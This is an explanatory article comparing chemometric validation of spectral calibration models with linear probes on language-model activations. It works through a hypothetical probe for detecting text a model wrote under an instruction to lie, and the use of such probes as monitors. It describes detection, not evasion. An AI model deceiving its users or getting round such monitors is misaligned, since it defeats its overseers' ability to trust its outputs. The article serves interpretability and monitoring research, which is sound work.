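# What chemometric validation practice teaches about trusting linear probes in neural networks

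## Spectra, activations and the linear models fitted to both

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of a text, such as its grammar or truthfulness, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. Researchers train the probe without changing the network. When the probe predicts well, they usually take that as evidence that the network represents the property in a form that a simple model can extract.

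Chemists have fitted the same kind of model for decades. Chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurement, developed around the problem of working out what a sample contains from the light it absorbs at hundreds or thousands of wavelengths, often with only a few dozen samples of known composition to learn from. In both chemometrics and neural network probing, the model is a weighted sum of many correlated numbers. The weights often outnumber the samples, so the model can fit nearly any labels, even random ones, and much of chemometric validation practice exists because of this.

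### Spectra and collinear wavelengths

A near-infrared spectrum records how strongly a sample absorbs light at each wavelength from about 780 to 2500 nanometres. The absorption comes from vibrating chemical bonds, mainly those that join hydrogen to carbon, oxygen or nitrogen. The fundamental vibrations of these bonds absorb at longer wavelengths. The near-infrared bands are overtones, at roughly whole multiples of the fundamental frequency, and combination bands, where the light excites two vibrations at once. These bands are weaker than the fundamental ones and overlap more, as Pellicorio, Colombo and Papetti explain in *Applications of NIR Spectroscopy and Chemometrics for Food Authentication and Safety* (2026). For example, the O–H bonds of water absorb near 1450 nm and at about 1900–1950 nm, and N–H bonds absorb at about 2050–2180 nm.

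Each band is a broad hump, so a spectrometer that takes a reading every half nanometre takes many readings of the same hump. When one sample holds more water than another, all of those readings go up together. This is called collinearity, which means the input variables correlate so strongly that each adds little information beyond its neighbours. A spectrum can have about as many variables as a language model's layer. *Multivariate method for prediction of fumonisins B1 and B2 and zearalenone*, a study of fungal toxins in Brazilian maize, used 236 samples with 4,200 absorbance values each to calibrate for one family of toxins.

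A linear model should work on such data because, by the Beer–Lambert law, absorbance is proportional to concentration. At a given wavelength, absorbance is $A = \varepsilon c l$, where $c$ is the concentration of the absorbing substance, $l$ is the length of the light's path through the sample and $\varepsilon$ is a constant for that substance at that wavelength. Foods and powders also scatter light, which makes the relation less linear, so chemists usually correct the spectra for scatter before fitting a model.

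### From spectrum to concentration

The spectrum alone does not give a concentration. Near-infrared spectroscopy is a "secondary" technique, in the words of *Development of FT-NIR Models for the Simultaneous Estimation of Chlorophyll and Nitrogen*: somebody first has to measure the quantity of interest in a set of samples by a slower laboratory method. A calibration model then relates the spectra to those reference values,

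$$\hat y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_dx_d,$$

with $x_j$ the absorbance at wavelength $j$. Once the chemist has the coefficients, a new sample needs only a scan.

The textbook way to find the coefficients is ordinary least squares, $b = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $X$ has one row per sample and one column per wavelength. With more columns than rows, the inverse does not exist. With fewer columns that are nearly collinear, it exists, but small errors in the data can change the coefficients greatly. In an invented example, three samples have mean-centred concentrations of −1, 0 and 1. Their absorbances are (−1, 0, 1) at one wavelength and (−1, 0.1, 0.9) at its neighbour. Least squares puts a weight of 1 on the first wavelength and 0 on the second. If the laboratory errs by 0.1 on two of the samples and reports concentrations of (−1, 0.1, 0.9), the weights become 0 and 1. The predictions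 for these three samples change by at most 0.1, but anyone who interpreted the weights chemically would reach the opposite conclusion about which wavelength matters.

Partial least squares (PLS) avoids this by regressing on a few directions through the data instead of on every wavelength separately. For a single outcome, with $X$ and $y$ mean-centred, computing one component takes four steps. The first three follow the notation of Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*.

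1. **Weights.** Set $w = X^\top y / \lVert X^\top y\rVert$. Each wavelength gets a weight proportional to its covariance with the outcome. Of all weight vectors of length 1, this one gives the combination $Xw$ that covaries most with $y$.
2. **Score.** Compute $t = Xw$, which boils each spectrum down to one number.
3. **Regression on the score.** Compute $q = t^\top y / t^\top t$. The prediction is $\hat y = qt$, so the coefficients on the original wavelengths are $qw$.
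4. **Deflation.** Compute $p = X^\top t / t^\top t$, subtract $tp^\top$ from $X$ and $qt$ from $y$, and go back to the first step with what remains.

PLS does not require inverting a matrix. In the three-sample case, one PLS component gives coefficients of about 0.52 and 0.50 with the correct reference values, and 0.50 and 0.48 with the erroneous ones. The two wavelengths get nearly equal weight, and the laboratory's error barely changes the coefficients. With a second component, however, PLS would give the same answer as least squares, including the flip, because there are only two wavelengths. The number of components, which someone has to choose, therefore controls how closely the model can fit accidents in the data. Grabska, Beć and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Quality Parameters of Apples by Spectroscopy*, also warn that severe collinearity can make even PLS coefficients unreliable.

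In the early 1960s, Karl Norris was using near-infrared spectroscopy to detect rot inside apples. Grabska and colleagues call him the founder of the discipline. Early instruments measured a handful of well-separated wavelengths, and ordinary regression was often enough. Chemometrics became a field in the 1960s and 1970s, led by Bruce Kowalski and Svante Wold among others, according to Spectroscopy's *From Latent Variables to Large Language Models* (2026). PLS regression dates from a 1984 paper by Wold and three co-authors. Many practitioners learned it from a gentler 1986 tutorial by Paul Geladi and Kowalski, according to *Different kinds of PLS weights, loadings, and what to look at?* (2009), by the software firm Eigenvector.

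To sort samples into classes, chemists use a variant of PLS called PLS discriminant analysis (PLS-DA). It codes class membership as a number, for example 0 for healthy and 1 for ill, runs PLS on that number as if it were a concentration, and assigns each new sample to a class by its predicted value. *Chemometric Methods for Classification and Feature Selection* (Cocchi, Biancolillo and Marini, 2018) points out that the older alternative, linear discriminant analysis, needs the inverse of a covariance matrix and therefore more samples than variables, which biological data sets rarely have. Users of PLS-DA often plot the first two scores of every sample against each other and look for separate clouds, but these score plots can mislead them.

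### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is what people mean by the activations there. Researchers often call each of its entries a neuron. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property takes that vector $h$ and computes

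$$P(y=1\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}.$$

This is logistic regression. The exponent contains the same weighted sum that the chemist uses, and the rest of the formula converts it into a probability.

The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, the multi-class version of the formula, at each layer of their image classifiers and prevented the probe from influencing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probe's error on validation images fell almost monotonically from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. They also warned that if a probe has enough features to fit random labels, its measurements "would be entirely meaningless". Early layers of Inception v3, which they also tested,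 had a few million features, so they fitted the probes there on a fixed random subset of those features.

Later researchers used probes to look in language models for the depth of words in a syntax tree, the truth of statements, and places and dates. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this history. Some of these researchers used methods familiar from chemometrics. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probe trained on principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, because the activations had more dimensions than there were examples. This is the approach of principal component regression, an older method related to PLS. PLS itself is commonly used to predict human-rated properties of words from their vectors in the language model BERT,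 and overfitting is a problem there too. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, reran such an analysis on 541 nouns with 768 dimensions each and found that 25 components worked best. Earlier studies had typically used between 50 and 300, enough to memorise the training words.

Most probes use neither device. They keep all the activations and add a penalty on large weights instead. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, minimise

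$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1+e^{-\tilde y_i(w^\top h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is +1 or −1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty the problem may have no solution at all. If some weights separate the two classes perfectly, then doubling them lowers the loss, doubling them again lowers it further, and the weights grow without limit. The penalty strength does much the same job as the number of PLS components, and somebody has to choose it too.

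In an invented example, a team wants a probe to detect whether a language model wrote an answer under an instruction to lie. The model has 40 layers with 4,096 activations each. The team collects 60 conversations of 20 sentences each, 1,200 sentences in all, and labels them by conversation, so every sentence written under the instruction counts as a positive, even if it is true. It holds out 12 conversations (240 sentences) and trains on the other 48 (960 sentences). At any one layer, the training data form a table with 960 rows and 4,096 columns. These columns are also collinear, simply because there are more columns than rows, so the weights can change in at least 3,136 independent directions without changing the training predictions.

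### Why any labelling will do

If $n \le d+1$ points in a $d$-dimensional space are in general position, a linear model can separate them under any labelling. General position here means that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. For example, if three points on a sheet of paper are not in a line, a straight line can separate any subset of them from the rest. With four points this can fail, for example when they are the corners of a square and opposite corners share a label.

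The general proof appends a 1 to each point to stand for the intercept and stacks the results into a matrix $\tilde X$ with $n$ rows and $d+1$ columns. General position makes the rows linearly independent, so the equation $\tilde X\theta = y$ has a solution for every $y$, including every string of +1s and −1s. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) makes a related argument for noisy training data. It builds the separating weights explicitly from vectors that each respond to only one training point, which illustrates fairly well how a linear model memorises.

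For the lie probe the limit is 4,097 points, and the team has only 960 training sentences. The probe could therefore fit any of their $2^{960}$ possible labellings, even if the labels recorded whether a conversation took place on a Tuesday or whether a coin came up heads. The same would be true with all 1,200 sentences. Going somewhat past the limit would not help much either, because Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that exactly half of all labellings are still separable at $2(d+1)$ points, here 8,194.

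The theorem can still apply when 20 sentences from one conversation have similar activations, because it only needs the activations to be linearly independent, and similar vectors can be. Near-duplicates do make some labellings harder to fit, because the probe needs very large weights to give opposite labels to two almost equal vectors, and a penalty discourages large weights. But the team labels by conversation, so near-duplicates share a label and the penalty has little effect.

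PLS-DA does not even look for a perfect separation, yet it finds one on data without any signal. Consider 23 healthy volunteers whose urine chemists have measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that records how hydrogen nuclei respond to radio waves in a magnetic field. Each spectrum has 382 channels. Divide the volunteers arbitrarily into groups of 11 and 12, fit PLS-DA, and the score plot shows two clearly separate groups. The standard check is

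$$Q^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

with each prediction $\hat y_i$ coming from a model that did not train on sample $i$. A perfect model scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores about 0. The arbitrary groups scored −0.18, so the model behind that convincing plot predicted worse than no model. Pure random numbers do as well as urine: with 40 rows and 100 columns, PLS-DA almost always separates two made-up classes perfectly.

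The first PLS component already shows where the illusion comes from. Code the classes as +1 and −1. Apart from a constant factor, the score of training sample $i$ is

$$t_i \propto x_i^\top X^\top y = y_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\ne i} y_j\,x_i^\top x_j.$$

The first term pushes every sample towards its own label, whatever that label is, because the weights were computed partly from that sample. If the data are independent random numbers with variance 1, this term is about $d$, while the sum over the other samples has a typical size of $\sqrt{(n-1)d}$. With 40 rows and 100 columns, these are about 100 and 62, and the gap widens with more columns or further components. A sample left out of the fit has no such first term, so its score is pure noise.

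Probes on real language models behave the same way. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts, half about topics that are politically sensitive in China and half matched controls. In Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 activations per layer, the probe classified its training prompts perfectly at each of the 12 layers tested. Probes for food versus technology did just as well. So did probes trained on shuffled labels, from the third layer onward, even with a weight penalty. On prompts left out of training, the shuffled-label probes dropped to chance, about 50%, while probes with the true labels stayed well above it. The perfect training score was therefore no evidence that Frank's probe had found a real pattern, although the held-out accuracy shows that it had.

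### What corresponds to what

The parallel extends beyond the algebra to terminology. A spectroscopy glossary written for chemists already pairs training data with calibration data, and transfer learning with calibration transfer. For probes, the correspondence is as follows:

| Chemometrics | Probing |
|---|---|
| Wavelength | Neuron (one entry of the activation vector) |
| Spectrum of a sample | Activations for a sentence at one layer and token position |
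| Reference value from the laboratory | Label |
| Calibration model | Linear probe |
| Number of PLS components | Strength of the weight penalty |
| Repeated scans of one specimen | Sentences from one conversation |
| Instrument | Model version |
| Sample matrix (everything in the sample besides the target substance) | Prompt context |
| Beer–Lambert law | Linear representation hypothesis |

The sample matrix matters because a chemical group's near-infrared bands can shift and change in strength with its surroundings, as *From Fingerprint Spectra to Intelligent Perception*, a review of methods for identifying ginseng, notes. A calibration for sugar in apple juice may therefore fail in honey, and a probe trained on short factual answers may likewise fail on long role-play. The instrument also matters. *Applications of Photonics in Agriculture Sector* lists frequent recalibration and poor agreement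 between instruments among the drawbacks of near-infrared work. For a probe, retraining the network is the closest equivalent to changing the spectrometer.

The comparison in the last row is the weakest. The linear representation hypothesis proposes that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, which would make a weighted sum the right tool. A good deal of evidence supports it, but it is still a hypothesis about trained networks, whereas the Beer–Lambert law follows from how light passes through matter. Chemists also know beforehand which wavelengths should matter. If a moisture calibration gives no weight to the region around 1450 nm, something is probably wrong. Nobody knows in advance what a particular neuron should contribute to a lie probe. Wavelengths are also ordered, so a chemist can keep or drop a whole band at a time, whereas the numbering of neurons is arbitrary.

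Other differences favour the probe. A spectrum changes a little with the lamp, the temperature and the way the powder sits in its cup, whereas running the same text through the same network twice gives the same activations, apart from rounding. This removes a source of error that chemists spend much effort on, but the results still depend on which conversations the team happened to collect.

Labelled text is also often easier to obtain than calibration samples, each of which needs a laboratory assay. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples at a fixed number of dimensions, held-out accuracy closely followed the ratio of examples to dimensions, with a median rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and observed accuracy across 12 settings. A team that can generate 100,000 sentences should therefore do so, but from more conversations rather than longer ones, since lengthening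 a conversation mostly adds near-copies. Even so, some probes are still trained on fewer examples than dimensions. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports one trained on 2,625 examples from 226 families, in a space of 5,376 dimensions.

Finally, a researcher can intervene on a network, for instance by adding the probe's direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes. A chemist cannot intervene on a spectrum this way, because a sample's absorbance at 1450 nm changes only if something about the sample does.

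## Stating the claim and setting aside test data that are new

Only a probe's score on held-out data counts as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on what a team claims about the probe and which data it counts as new for that claim. The team should decide both before it trains anything.

### Five claims

"The probe works" can mean at least five things. For the lie probe, they would need the following tests:

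| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts the labels better than chance | Held-out conversations, compared with the scores the same procedure gets on shuffled labels |
| It reads the concept and not a correlate | Conversations in which the two come apart, such as ones with an equally long and odd instruction that does not ask for lies |
| It works on a named population, such as customer-service chats | A sample of that population |
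| Particular neurons or directions carry the information | Refitting on resampled conversations to see whether the weights stay the same, and removing the chosen neurons to see whether accuracy falls |
| The network uses the information | Changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted |

Success on one of these tests is little evidence of success on the others. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes then classified activations by which version produced them. These labels were clearly predictable, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 at the best layer for every model. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores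 a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5, and shuffled labels gave about 0.5.

The evidence for the other claims was weaker. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. This is hard to reconcile with another result, in which four of the five models stayed above 0.99 on questions from a different benchmark, MMLU. Fine-tuning also leaves a trace of its own, which could be confounded with the honesty signal. Two versions fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty were just as easy to tell apart, with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00. That trace lay in a different direction from the honesty signal, which is somewhat reassuring. Finally, Zolfaghari added the probe's direction to the activations while the models were generating text. The rate of wrong answers did not change consistently, and much of the text that Zolfaghari inspected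 had become repetitive, so the experiment gave no reliable evidence that the models use this direction.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, did find such evidence in a more artificial setting. They gave six language models long strings of letters from hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a letter at each step. An ideal predictor keeps track of how probable each state is, and linear probes could read these probabilities from the activations. The researchers then intervened on the part of the activations that the probe had identified. The models' predictions stayed roughly as good as before when the researchers wrote in the right probabilities, but became much worse with unrelated ones.

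Chemists have the same trouble with calibration models. They often test these models with cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, or folds, and holds out each in turn while training on the rest. *The importance of choosing a proper validation strategy in predictive models* (2023), a chemometrics tutorial, warns that a model can pass cross-validation and still misrepresent the data.

### Camacho's rules

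Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, condenses chemometric and machine-learning practice into five rules:

1. Use independent data for building the model and for testing it. Building includes choosing settings such as the number of PLS components.
2. Make the test set, the population of interest and the real use of the model consistent with each other.
3. Measure performance by an objective criterion that fits the real use.
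4. Always report relevant baselines.
5. When comparing models, consider both statistical and practical significance.

It is hard to say what "independent" means in the first rule. Camacho answers this with the second rule, which is to copy the conditions of use. A hospital that wants a blood test for its own patients may only need to try it on two more groups of patients from the same hospital. If the blood test has to work anywhere, the samples should come from another laboratory. Splitting a single data set cannot produce independent test data, because whatever happened during data collection affects both halves.

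### What makes a sample new

Chemists often scan a specimen several times. Two scans of one apple differ mainly by measurement noise, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can score well by recognising the apple. All scans of an apple therefore belong on the same side of the split. Production-line samples taken close together in time also resemble each other, so the test set should come from a separate period, with a gap between it and the training data long enough for the correlation to fade. If the process drifts and the factory will use the model for six months without an update, Camacho would also put six months between the training data and the test data.

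A random split does not account for any of this. In drug discovery, where teams often hold out a random 20–30% of their compounds, *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (2024) warns that the resulting scores are often too optimistic. In small data sets, a random split can also make the score too low. If a data set has ten samples from each class, and three of the four held out happen to be positive, the training set has seven positives and nine negatives. A model that has learned only which class is more common will predict "negative" every time and score 25%, when it should score 50%. Stratified splits prevent this by keeping the class proportions equal on both sides, but they do not solve the problem of repeated scans.

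Preprocessing can leak information too. Chemists usually centre their data by subtracting each wavelength's average, and often scale it by dividing by the wavelength's spread. These averages and spreads are part of the model, so they should come from the training samples alone. If a new version of the language model shifts all activations in one direction, and a team centres its test sentences on their own average, the centring removes the shift and the test score looks fine. In use, the probe receives one sentence at a time, so there is no such average to subtract. The shift remains, and the probe's threshold is in the wrong place. Dividing each activation vector by its own length is harmless because it uses only that sentence. Choosing wavelengths or neurons on the full data set is a much worse leak, since that choice usually depends on the labels.

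Some probing studies already handle this. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the researchers compute each probe's scaling values from the training fold only, save them with the probe, and apply them to every other data set.

### The dispute over systematic splits

Some chemists choose the training set with the Kennard–Stone algorithm instead of splitting at random. The algorithm first picks the two samples that differ most, then repeatedly adds the sample farthest from its nearest chosen sample until the training set is full. With samples at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on one axis and a training set of three, it picks 0 and 10, then 5, and leaves 4 and 6 for testing.

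A systematic split has the advantage that the training set covers the whole range of the data, but the test samples mostly lie between training samples, where prediction is easy. A random split might have held out the sample at 10 and forced the model to extrapolate. Camacho points out that real samples do not arrive in such a systematic way, and cites earlier work in which systematic splits gave poor estimates of performance. He does not rule them out, but wants users to justify them and preferably combine them with other methods.

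*Investigating the influence of data splitting on the predictive ability* took six good published models that predict a compound's properties from its structure, and rebuilt each under five splitting rules, including three variants of Kennard–Stone. It judged the rules by the models' scores on the resulting test sets. But a rule can raise the score either by producing a better model or by leaving easier test samples, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. A chemist who can afford only 50 laboratory assays may have good reason to choose the training samples by Kennard–Stone, but should first set aside a test set that resembles the samples the model will be used on.

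### Which texts belong together

For a probe, the equivalent of two scans of one apple is two texts with a common origin, such as two sentences from one conversation. The sentences share a topic and a style, and because a language model computes each activation from all the preceding text, the activations for sentence 12 also depend on sentences 1 to 11. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026), which studies probes for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, keeps all steps of a task in one fold.

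Texts can also share a template. For *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), researchers filled 340 sentence contexts with pairs of descriptions such as "man" and "woman". They kept each context, and both sentences of each pair, in a single fold. They also had a language model paraphrase the sentences to see how much the results depended on the templates. Translations are near-copies too. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes separate probes for Chinese and English, so that no probe trains on a translation of a scenario in its test set. In one of its two data sets, each test fold is an entire type of scenario left out of training.

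Generated data can contain unplanned duplicates. In the experiment with models fine-tuned on random data, Zolfaghari found identical and near-identical activations in both the training and test sets, and had to group the data and repeat the analysis. A team that generates 10,000 examples with a language model should therefore compare the test texts with the training texts, and keep all examples from the same seed prompt in the same set.

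### How much grouping changes the score

Several researchers have run the same probe with and without grouping, and the effect ranges from none to very large. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports the largest increase from an ungrouped split. It evaluates methods for predicting whether a language model will answer questions about scientists correctly. The AUROC of one method, a small neural network trained on activations, was 0.730 when all questions about a person stayed on one side of the split and 0.904 when they did not. The AUROC of a perturbation-based method rose only from 0.908 to 0.917, so the ungrouped split would have made the two methods look almost equally good.

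*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for linear probes, although these read the model's output weights instead of its activations. A language model has one row of output weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the probes predicted from a row whether its token belonged to a category such as animals. Under a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training set, for example "Dog" for "dog". Keeping variants on the same side of the split lowered the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, from 0.874 to 0.841. The drop was modest, but one category fell to 0.5. It had 24 tokens from only 14 words, and its earlier score had come entirely from the variants.

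In other studies, grouping made little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that keeping all variants of a problem together changed AUROC by at most 0.003 across five models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that grouping changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, and Zolfaghari's largest drop in AUROC was 0.0192.

A leaky split can even make a probe look worse. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) used a data set with two versions of every question, one whose passage contradicts the usual answer and one whose passage does not. When Yen split the rows at random, accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below the 50% expected by chance. When both versions of each question were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was 56%.

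These results make sense if the effect of a leak depends on how well the group predicts the label. "Dog" and "dog" are always in the same category, and a model that knows little about a scientist will probably get several questions about that person wrong. Recognising the word or the person therefore helps a probe predict the label. Recognising the question does not help in Zolfaghari's data, where each question occurs with both labels, and recognising the near-copy does harm in Yen's data, where it always has the opposite label. Ceiling effects probably matter too, since a probe with an AUROC already near 1 on grouped data cannot gain much from a leak.

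The lie probe is the most vulnerable to a random split, because all 20 sentences of a conversation share a label. If the team held out 20% of the 1,200 sentences at random, about 59 of the 60 conversations would have sentences in both the training and test sets. The probe could then score well by recognising conversations, without any information about lying. The team therefore holds out 12 whole conversations.

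The order of positions within a text also matters, and Balcells and colleagues tested how much. They trained their main probes on a random fifth of the last 5,000 positions in a string, so most test positions had training positions close by. They then repeated the evaluation with a block split, training on the first 1,000 of these positions and testing on the other 4,000, and also tested the probes on different strings. The median $R^2$, the share of variance that the probe explains, was 0.986 with random positions, 0.970 with blocks and 0.976 on new strings. For one process that changes state very slowly, the values in one model were 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74. Leakage may not explain all of that drop. The researchers suggest that a short block of a slow process may expose the probe to too few of the possible states, but they did not test this.

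### What 240 sentences are worth

Holding out whole conversations removes the leak, but the 240 test sentences still do not amount to 240 independent tests. If the probe misjudges one sentence in a conversation, it will probably misjudge others there too. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between its being right on one sentence and its being right on another from the same conversation. With $n$ test sentences in conversations of $m$ sentences each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

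$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single sentence. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With $\rho = 0.3$ it is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 240 sentences carry as much information as about 36 independent ones.

Suppose the probe classifies 80% of the sentences correctly. Treating the sentences as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 75% to 85%. Accounting for the design effect widens it to about 67% to 93%, which is still too narrow because it relies on a normal approximation with only 12 conversations. Doubling the length of each conversation to 40 sentences raises the effective number of sentences only from 36 to 38, and even longer conversations can't raise it above 40. Doubling the number of test conversations instead raises it to 72.

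A simple way to account for this is to resample whole conversations, with replacement, and recompute the score each time. Yen similarly resampled the people that the test claims were about. The interval for one AUROC was 0.866 to 0.939 with this grouping and 0.863 to 0.940 without it. The grouping made little difference because the 67 positive claims concerned 63 different people. The correction is large for the lie probe, which has 20 sentences per group.

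### Measures and base rates

Camacho's third rule is to choose a measure that fits the use, and he shows with a simulation how a popular measure, the AUROC, can fail. He scored a noisy classifier on 1,000 cases ten times, with fresh data each time. The AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 with 30% positives, but ranged from 0.77 to 0.89 with 1% positives.

With 1% positives, a test set of 1,000 cases has only ten. The AUROC is the average, over the positives, of the share of negatives that score lower, so a single positive that slips from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers it by 0.1. With 300 positives, the drop is about 0.003. Camacho concludes that AUROC is unstable for rare classes, but the cause is the small number of positives, not their small share. With 1% positives in 100,000 cases, there would be 1,000 positives and the AUROC would be steady. For the lie probe, this means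 counting conversations rather than sentences. If six of the 12 test conversations are positive, they contain 120 positive sentences, but a design effect of 6.7 makes these equivalent to only about 18 independent ones, so the AUROC could easily be off by several hundredths.

Counting errors is more stable but can mislead in another way. With 1% positives, Camacho's classifier made between 112 and 135 errors, while answering "negative" every time would make only ten. He then counted a missed positive as 100 errors and a false alarm as one, as might suit a test for a dangerous disease. Always answering "negative" now counts as 1,000 errors, and the classifier does better than that if it finds at least two of the ten positives. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on how each kind of mistake is weighted, and Camacho wants experts in the application to set those weights.

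AUROC also doesn't depend on how common positives are in use. Suppose the lie probe catches 90% of the sentences written under an instruction to lie and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. In a test set with equal numbers of both, 95% of its alarms are correct. If one sentence in 100 was written under such an instruction, 15% are correct. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so a team that wants to use the probe as a monitor should also report what share of its alarms would be false at a realistic base rate.

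### Baselines

The fourth rule is to compare against baselines, because even a trivial model may score well. Camacho generated 20 samples with ten variables that had no relation to the outcome, and plotted the cross-validated error of PLS models against the number of components. No PLS model improved on a model with no components, which always predicts the average and had an error of about 30. Without that baseline, the curve's minimum at two components would look like a reason to choose two. Camacho also recommends running the whole analysis on random data, since a good score there reveals a leak.

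The simplest baseline for a classifier is to guess the most common class every time. The probes in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* predict how a language model reacts to an error inserted into its reasoning. Guessing the most common class would have scored 67% on the default sample. On a more balanced sample, the probes still beat this baseline by 13 to 29 percentage points.

A better baseline is a simple model that uses easily measured features of the text. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a language model is about to write correct code, with an AUROC of 0.881. Longer prompts might be harder, so the researchers also trained several kinds of model to predict correctness from prompt length alone, using the same data splits. The probe did far better than all of them, even after the researchers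 removed the part of the activations that prompt length could explain.

He and colleagues used a baseline that chemists lack, the same network before training. They asked a language model questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" and trained a probe on its activations to predict which number was larger. The probe was right almost every time on the fully trained model, but it was also right 86% of the time on the network with its initial random weights. He and colleagues had kept each pair of numbers in one fold, but the individual numbers still appeared in both training and test data. The probe could therefore have learned a separate value for each number. They conclude that their result does not show that the model encodes the comparison. Testing that claim would require folds that separate the individual numbers, not just the pairs.

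### When one model beats another

Camacho illustrates the fifth rule by cross-validating four versions of PLS ten times on simulated data with 20 samples. Plain PLS did worst in the first repetition and best in the ninth. Over all ten, two versions that selected variables did best, but the difference between them could easily have been chance (p = 0.26). Plain PLS ran in 1.3 seconds, while the others took 17 to 26, and for some uses that would matter more than a slightly better score.

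He adds that once a model's error rate falls below that of the labels, further gains in accuracy have little practical value. The lie data contain label errors because each sentence is labeled according to its conversation. If a quarter of the sentences written under the instruction are true and half the test set is positive, a perfect lie detector would score only 87.5%. A probe that scores 95% must be detecting something besides lies, most likely the instruction.

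The team will also have 40 layers to choose from. If the best layer scores 84% and the second-best 82%, the difference is five sentences out of 240, and all five could come from one conversation.

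## Choosing layers, neurons and wavelengths without biasing the score

If the team behind the lie probe tries five token positions in each sentence at each of the 40 layers, it has 200 probes to choose from and will keep the one with the best score. That score is too high, because it is probably partly due to chance, and the same luck won't recur on new conversations. Statisticians call this selection bias. Chemists face the same bias when they choose wavelengths, and they have measured how large it can get.

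### How chemists choose wavelengths

A moisture calibration may need only the regions around a few water bands. Leaving out the other wavelengths removes noise and makes the model easier to interpret. *Review of Variable Selection Methods for Discriminant-Type Problems in Chemometrics* (2022) sorts selection methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods, the last of which select variables while fitting the model.

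A filter ranks the variables and keeps those above a threshold. The simplest ranking uses the F-ratio, which divides the variation between classes at one wavelength by the variation within them. It treats each wavelength separately and so ignores collinearity. Other rankings start from a fitted PLS model. The selectivity ratio divides the part of a wavelength's variance that the model reproduces by the part it leaves over. The VIP score (variable importance in projection) is

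$$\mathrm{VIP}_j=\sqrt{\frac{d\sum_a v_a w_{ja}^2}{\sum_a v_a}},$$

where $d$ is the number of wavelengths, $w_{ja}$ is the weight of wavelength $j$ in component $a$, and $v_a$ is the variation in the outcome that the component explains. The squared weights of a component add up to 1, so the squared VIP scores always average 1, and many analysts keep every wavelength that scores above 1. This is a lenient threshold. In a one-component model of pure noise the weights are roughly normally distributed, so about 32% of the variables would pass.

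A wrapper builds models on many subsets of the variables and keeps the subset that performs best. Forward selection starts with no variables and adds the most helpful one at each step, while backward elimination starts with all of them and drops the least helpful. Genetic algorithms imitate evolution by starting from a random population of subsets, combining pairs of good ones, and occasionally adding or removing a variable at random. *Variable selection with genetic algorithms using repeated cross-validation of PLS regression models* (Kepplinger, Filzmoser and Varmuza, 2017) used one to select from 2,688 numbers describing each molecule in order to predict how long 209 compounds take to pass through a gas chromatograph. With 4,000 subsets in each of 300 generations, the algorithm went through about 1.2 million candidates.

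In interval PLS, the chemist cuts the spectrum into, say, 20 equal intervals and fits a separate PLS model to each, so there are only 20 models to compare. The chemist then keeps the interval with the lowest cross-validated error. Neighbouring wavelengths are collinear, so keeping or dropping them together loses little information.

Uninformative variable elimination compares the wavelengths with noise that the chemist adds on purpose:

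1. Append a column of random numbers for every wavelength, scaled down so far that the new columns do not disturb the model.
2. Fit PLS many times, leaving out a different sample each time, and record all the coefficients.
3. For every variable, real or artificial, divide the mean of its coefficient by the standard deviation. The scale of the column cancels out, so this measure of stability is comparable for both kinds.
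4. Keep the wavelengths that are more stable than the most stable noise column.

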